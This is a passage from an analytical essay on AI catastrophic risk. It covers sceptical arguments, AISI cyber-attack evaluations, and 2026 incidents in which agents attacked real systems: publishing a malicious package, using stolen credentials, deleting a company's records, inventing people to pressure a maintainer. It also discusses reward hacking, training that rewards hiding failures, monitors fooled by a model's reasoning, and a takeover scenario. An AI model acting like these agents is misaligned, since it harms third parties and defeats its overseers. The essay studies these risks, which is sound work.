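The strongest sceptical reply concerns the physical world. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI grants that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but he doubts that one system could use that ability to seize power. Bostrom imagined an AI secretly making vast numbers of tiny robots that release nerve gas. Lee replies that building such robots, if they are possible at all, would take years of trial and error, extremely expensive machines, and many people, who would want to know what they were helping to build and why.

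When Lee put this to him in an interview, Bostrom answered that a cleverer designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are wrong, like Lego bricks that click into place. It is reasonable to think such designs would need fewer experiments, and engineers often choose them for that reason. But the designer would still need a factory, and nobody knows whether such designs exist for the machines Bostrom had in mind.

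Lee also relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners fail because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Lee argues that an AI would face the same difficulty, and that armies and weapons makers would not share what they know with it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could run the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could damage it, since a saboteur can black out a city without knowing how to run its power stations efficiently.

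Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a related argument from "checkpoints". Before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to:

- build a superintelligence
- give up control of the resources it runs on
- automate the whole economy
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- fail to switch it off

People could stop at any of these points. Blake Richards and colleagues, whom the paper cites, add that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity as long as it needed people for electricity and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen.

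Swoboda and colleagues accept that the first checkpoint is promising but doubt the others. They reply that a superintelligence would, by definition, plan and persuade better than people, so it could make money on financial markets and shape public opinion to get what it needed. This reply assumes much of what is in dispute with anyone who thinks limited information keeps markets and people hard to predict. The evidence that AI persuades better than trained people is also still mixed.

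Karnofsky argues that AI systems could cause a catastrophe without superhuman persuasion. He expects people to put AI throughout the economy, including in robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. The systems could behave well until they had a chance to act together. They could use money, threats or honest promises to recruit allies, who could rent property and servers in their own names. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars also have warning signs and can still begin quickly once the rebels see an opportunity.

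The physical bottlenecks are therefore a much greater obstacle to a lone system that has just escaped than to systems people already rely on, because people would have built the factories and connected the power for those systems for their own reasons. The dependence on people that Richards and colleagues point to also gives a hostile AI a reason to wait before it kills anyone, but no reason to leave people in charge. This dependence protects people only from an AI that understands it and acts carefully, which a reckless system might not do.

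### Attacks on computer networks

In computer security, an agent can try something and see the result within seconds, and it needs no factory. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that AISI uses to measure how well models carry out attacks. The Last Ones is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

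AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* give these results, all from 2026:

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) | None |
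| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

Completing a long chain of steps requires high reliability. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4 per cent to finish six times in ten. The real ranges require less reliability because a model can retry a step. So the unevenness METR found in long tasks does not prevent this kind of success.

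The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and makes no claim about well-defended ones. Some sceptics who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating point out that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it also means two companies had built models with these abilities.

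A 30 per cent success rate protects a single well-watched network much better than it protects a population of carelessly watched ones. An attacker who needs one particular network will usually fail if the first failed attempt alerts its defenders. But one who will settle for any of ten similar networks has a 97 per cent chance of capturing at least one (1 − 0.7^10), if the attempts are independent.

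Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, but they may not have long. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download performed about as well in cyber tests as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this lag doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the jump in performance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

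### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026 several agents attacked real systems during tests like these. Anthropic has described four incidents, involving seven runs in total. In each, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

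AISI had an incident of its own in July, during the test where one agent left messages for others. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

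These agents had no extraordinary foresight. They were stuck on an exercise, and some were mistaken about where they were. They still caused damage or tried to, which is direct evidence that a limited system is not necessarily harmless. But the damage was small, and Anthropic and AISI had run the models without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have. In AISI's case, ordinary precautions stopped the worst attempts, as the sceptics would expect in a world with defenders. AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

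Models from more than one company have shown this behaviour. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### A trial with novices in the laboratory

Biology is slower and requires manual skill, so it is a better test of whether physical work limits the danger. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, access to AI models evidently did not make beginners competent at laboratory work. Of those who could use the models, 5.2 per cent completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

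Those percentages correspond to only 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested 2026 models. The result supports the view that reading instructions is no substitute for practice, at least for beginners. We can infer little from it about how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack only some of the knowledge.

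### When ignorance causes the harm

Limits on data and sensing reduce what an AI could do, though not by enough to rule out a catastrophe. They can also make a system more dangerous, because both the system and the people who train it have to work from incomplete evidence.

Suppose a developer trains an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that goes for the coin and an agent that just runs to the right would earn the same reward in every game. Even a billion more such games would not show the developer which agent she has. When the coin is moved elsewhere, the second agent runs skilfully past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's abilities carry over to the new setting but the intended goal does not, so making it more capable only helps it pursue the wrong goal.

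*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some gap of this kind is unavoidable. Training data are always a finite sample, and many more rules fit the sample than fit the world. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained to recognise insects from ordinary photographs fails when the background is unusual, because it has learned to associate insects with leaves.

They also argue that the gap becomes dangerous when a system optimises hard. This is a version of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. A simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose an action of size x is really worth 10x − x², but the developer has seen only actions of size 1, each worth 9, and concludes that the value is 9x:

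| Size of action | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 |
| 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 20 | 180 | −200 |

A weak system limited to an action of size 3 does a fair amount of good, but a system powerful enough to take an action of size 20 causes a disaster, even though it has the same information and calculates correctly.

Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance where the turning point lies, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. They think the worst form of the problem, in which more optimisation makes things worse without bound, is plausibly the normal case. They argue that the gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome, though this is more a judgement than a proof. A cautious agent could also avoid the disaster in the table by noticing that it has no data on large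 actions and staying near those it has seen. But to do this, the agent has to treat its objective as uncertain, and training usually gives it a score to maximise.

Heylighen rejects the idea that an AI would optimise one objective regardless of everything else. He argues that language models absorb human values from human writing. He also argues from the frame problem that no machine could correctly calculate the best way to turn the universe into paperclips, because the possible consequences of an action in an open world multiply too fast for any computer to evaluate them all.

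That may well be right about the perfect optimiser, but a system can pursue a crude score without calculating every consequence, and it is likely to get wrong the consequences it leaves out. Heylighen accepts that AI agents exploit loopholes in their rewards. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a recent example, in which all five models AISI examined used shortcuts or forbidden actions to find the hidden answers in cyber tests.

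Training can reward deception when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks, and its raters read its final reports but not the error messages. They approve of 70 per cent of its work if it reports its failures, and all of it if it hides them. Training strengthens whatever behaviour wins approval, so the assistant learns to hide its failures, and more ratings of the same kind reinforce the habit.

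The raters could investigate one report in ten thoroughly. If each approval earns the assistant one point, they would have to deduct more than nine points for every hidden failure they found for honesty to score higher on average. They would also need to be able to find these failures, which becomes harder as the work gets more complicated.

### Did the agents know that the attacks were real?

The test incidents look at first like another case of harm from missing information, since the instructions wrongly told the agents they had no internet access. Anthropic explained its first three incidents this way in July. It described them as closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation.

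Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated in spite of considerable evidence, and that they were also reckless. To test this, its researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence in front of them. The three models it has studied closely behaved differently:

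- Mythos 5 kept insisting in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the setting was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake it stopped at once, but in most of the reruns it carried on attacking.
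- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often.

Better information would therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but much less with Mythos 5. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The outputs contained the evidence, and the model could interpret it when it had no task to finish.

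Mythos 5 also responded to several signs that its setting was real by noting that its next step would work either way. In the tiger problem, listening is worthwhile because opening the wrong door loses 100 points. An agent that counts only progress on its task, and makes the same progress whether or not the setting is real, has no reason to give up even one point to find out whether real people would suffer. This is unreliability rather than ignorance, in the terms used at the start, and better sensors would not fix it.

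The bias also defeated a safeguard in testing. Anthropic found that new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including the cyber filters on a released model.

Newer models are still sometimes willing to take severely harmful actions, but less often. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated that the setting was simulated. Because it was, the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

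AISI is less sure about its own incident. It can't say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

### Can developers keep dangerous knowledge out?

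If some catastrophes depend on particular knowledge, developers could try to keep that knowledge out of a system. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered the training data to remove biology text that could help someone make weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did badly on proxy questions about biological threats but did as well as unfiltered models on other tests.

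Most safeguards are added after the main training, for example by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who can download the model can train them away. Filtering the training data was much harder to undo, as the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. The filters also removed a lot of harmless text, but *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own summary of the project, cites the small effect on performance as evidence that filtering is practical.

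The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes facts from a model's memory but leaves its ability to understand them, so it protects least against the most capable models and against agents that can look things up.

Results for models trained directly on biological sequences are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants) out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites work in which further training on 110 viral sequences partly restored the missing abilities. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse such a model but does not block them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation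 Models* reports that even after filtering, some harmful knowledge may remain in the model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. This is possibly because related organisms share biological patterns, so a model can infer part of what was filtered out. In October 2026, AISI similarly found that filtering for protein models was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

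Delay can still be valuable. If restoring the knowledge takes skill, data and computing power, fewer people will manage it. But GovAI points out that coding agents are changing how much skill such work requires, so this protection may weaken as AI improves.

Filtering is also much less suitable for computer security, because attackers find flaws using largely the same knowledge that programmers need to repair them. In this field, developers have to restrict what a system can reach and do, through isolated networks, limited permissions or the compulsory waiting periods that Luuk recommends. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
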